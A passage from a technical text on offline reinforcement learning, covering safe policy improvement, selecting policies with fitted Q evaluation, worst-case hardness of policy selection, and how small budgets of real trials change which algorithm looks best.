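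A strict threshold treats an action with N − 1 records very differently from one with N. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead uses the uncertainty of each action's value to limit how far the policy may move. It reports significantly better results than earlier safe methods, while keeping a guarantee. When people collected the data, the baseline's probabilities may be unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that estimating the baseline from the log can still give a guarantee relative to the true baseline, and reports little loss of performance. All these guarantees mean little when the baseline is poor, because a policy can match it and still be poor.

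### Selecting with a second estimator

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each of many coefficients, then rank the policies with a separate estimator. A common choice is fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which holds a policy fixed and repeatedly fits Q(s,a) to r + γQ(s′,π(s′)). Unlike the Q function from training, the FQE estimate was not used to train the policy.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks and ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value. A quarter of the policies came from imitation, half from CRR, which imitates logged actions with high estimated values, and a quarter from D4PG, which maximises Q with no penalty. The Q functions learned in training overestimated the value of nearly all the policies. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG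 had the highest estimated values but the lowest true values.

FQE greatly reduced the overestimates. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and CRR, but remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. FQE therefore worked best for policies that already stayed near the data and was least reliable where the lack of a penalty had done the most harm.

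*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that selecting a policy is as hard as evaluating one in the worst case. Suppose a method could reliably choose the better of two policies. We could use it to compare π with an alternative whose value we know, raising that value if the method chooses π and lowering it otherwise. If values lie between 0 and 1, seven such comparisons would locate π's value to within 0.01. In the worst case, selection therefore needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon, as evaluation does, unless we assume something about the data or the candidates.

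They also tested selection on two Atari games, using CQL policies that differed in their conservatism coefficient and length of training. They split one million logged steps evenly between training and selection. Neither FQE nor a method based on errors in the Q-learning target consistently beat choosing a policy at random. The second method sometimes favoured policies that had barely trained, because their Q values and errors were both small. On simple control tasks, shortlisting ten policies with FQE and then picking one with the second method worked better than using either method alone.

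These results are less encouraging than those of Paine and colleagues, probably because the Atari logs did not cover all the candidate policies well. FQE also has settings of its own, such as the size of its network, so using it as a second estimator shifts part of the tuning problem to FQE itself. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) proposes ways to choose these settings.

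### A small budget of real trials

When real trials are possible, an offline method only has to produce a good shortlist. For this reason, *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires a ranking of policies instead of a single best one.

Many published results quietly assume a large number of trials, because researchers choose the best settings by running policies in the simulator. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how algorithms would compare with fewer. If N trained policies have true values v_1 ≤ … ≤ v_N and we try B different ones chosen at random, the expected value of the best is

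Σ_i v_i · binom(i − 1, B − 1) / binom(N, B)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Policy i is the best of those tried when the other B − 1 all come from the i − 1 policies ranked below it.

The table shows their figures for the simulated Hopper robot, which they calculated from another group's published results. The last column gives the best policy over all settings, with the number of settings in brackets:

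| Algorithm | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 8 trials | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 (3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30) |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 (15) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12) |

Imitation is the better choice with up to four trials, but CQL wins easily in the last column, the only one a conventional comparison would include. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals in finance and energy tasks. With few trials, choosing policies at random was often competitive with FQE and other selection methods, and choosing the policies closest to the logged actions often worked reasonably well.

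Their calculation assumes that each trial reveals a policy's true value. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, instead count individual episodes, each of which gives a noisy result. They trained 20 policies per algorithm on each of nine datasets, then repeatedly drew eight and let a bandit algorithm decide which to test next. No offline RL algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, ranked first for at least one episode budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four.

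More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had lower average scores than the best ones but occasionally did extremely well. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one policy always scores 85, while seven others each score 100 a fifth of the time and 50 otherwise. After one episode each, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the seven has scored 100 and looks best. After ten episodes each, the chance that any of the seven averages 85 or more is below 1%. The optimizer's curse therefore affects real trials too, but repeating them corrects it.

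Smaller differences between policies take more trials to detect. On the news site, a standard test with 80% power needs about 1,900 visits per policy to distinguish click rates of 4% and 6%, and about 8,100 to distinguish 5% and 6%. A short trial can therefore show that a coefficient is far too small, but choosing between reasonable coefficients takes much longer. For a language model, the equivalent is to have people judge new responses from each candidate. Scoring those responses with the reward model used in training would reintroduce the errors the penalty was meant to control.
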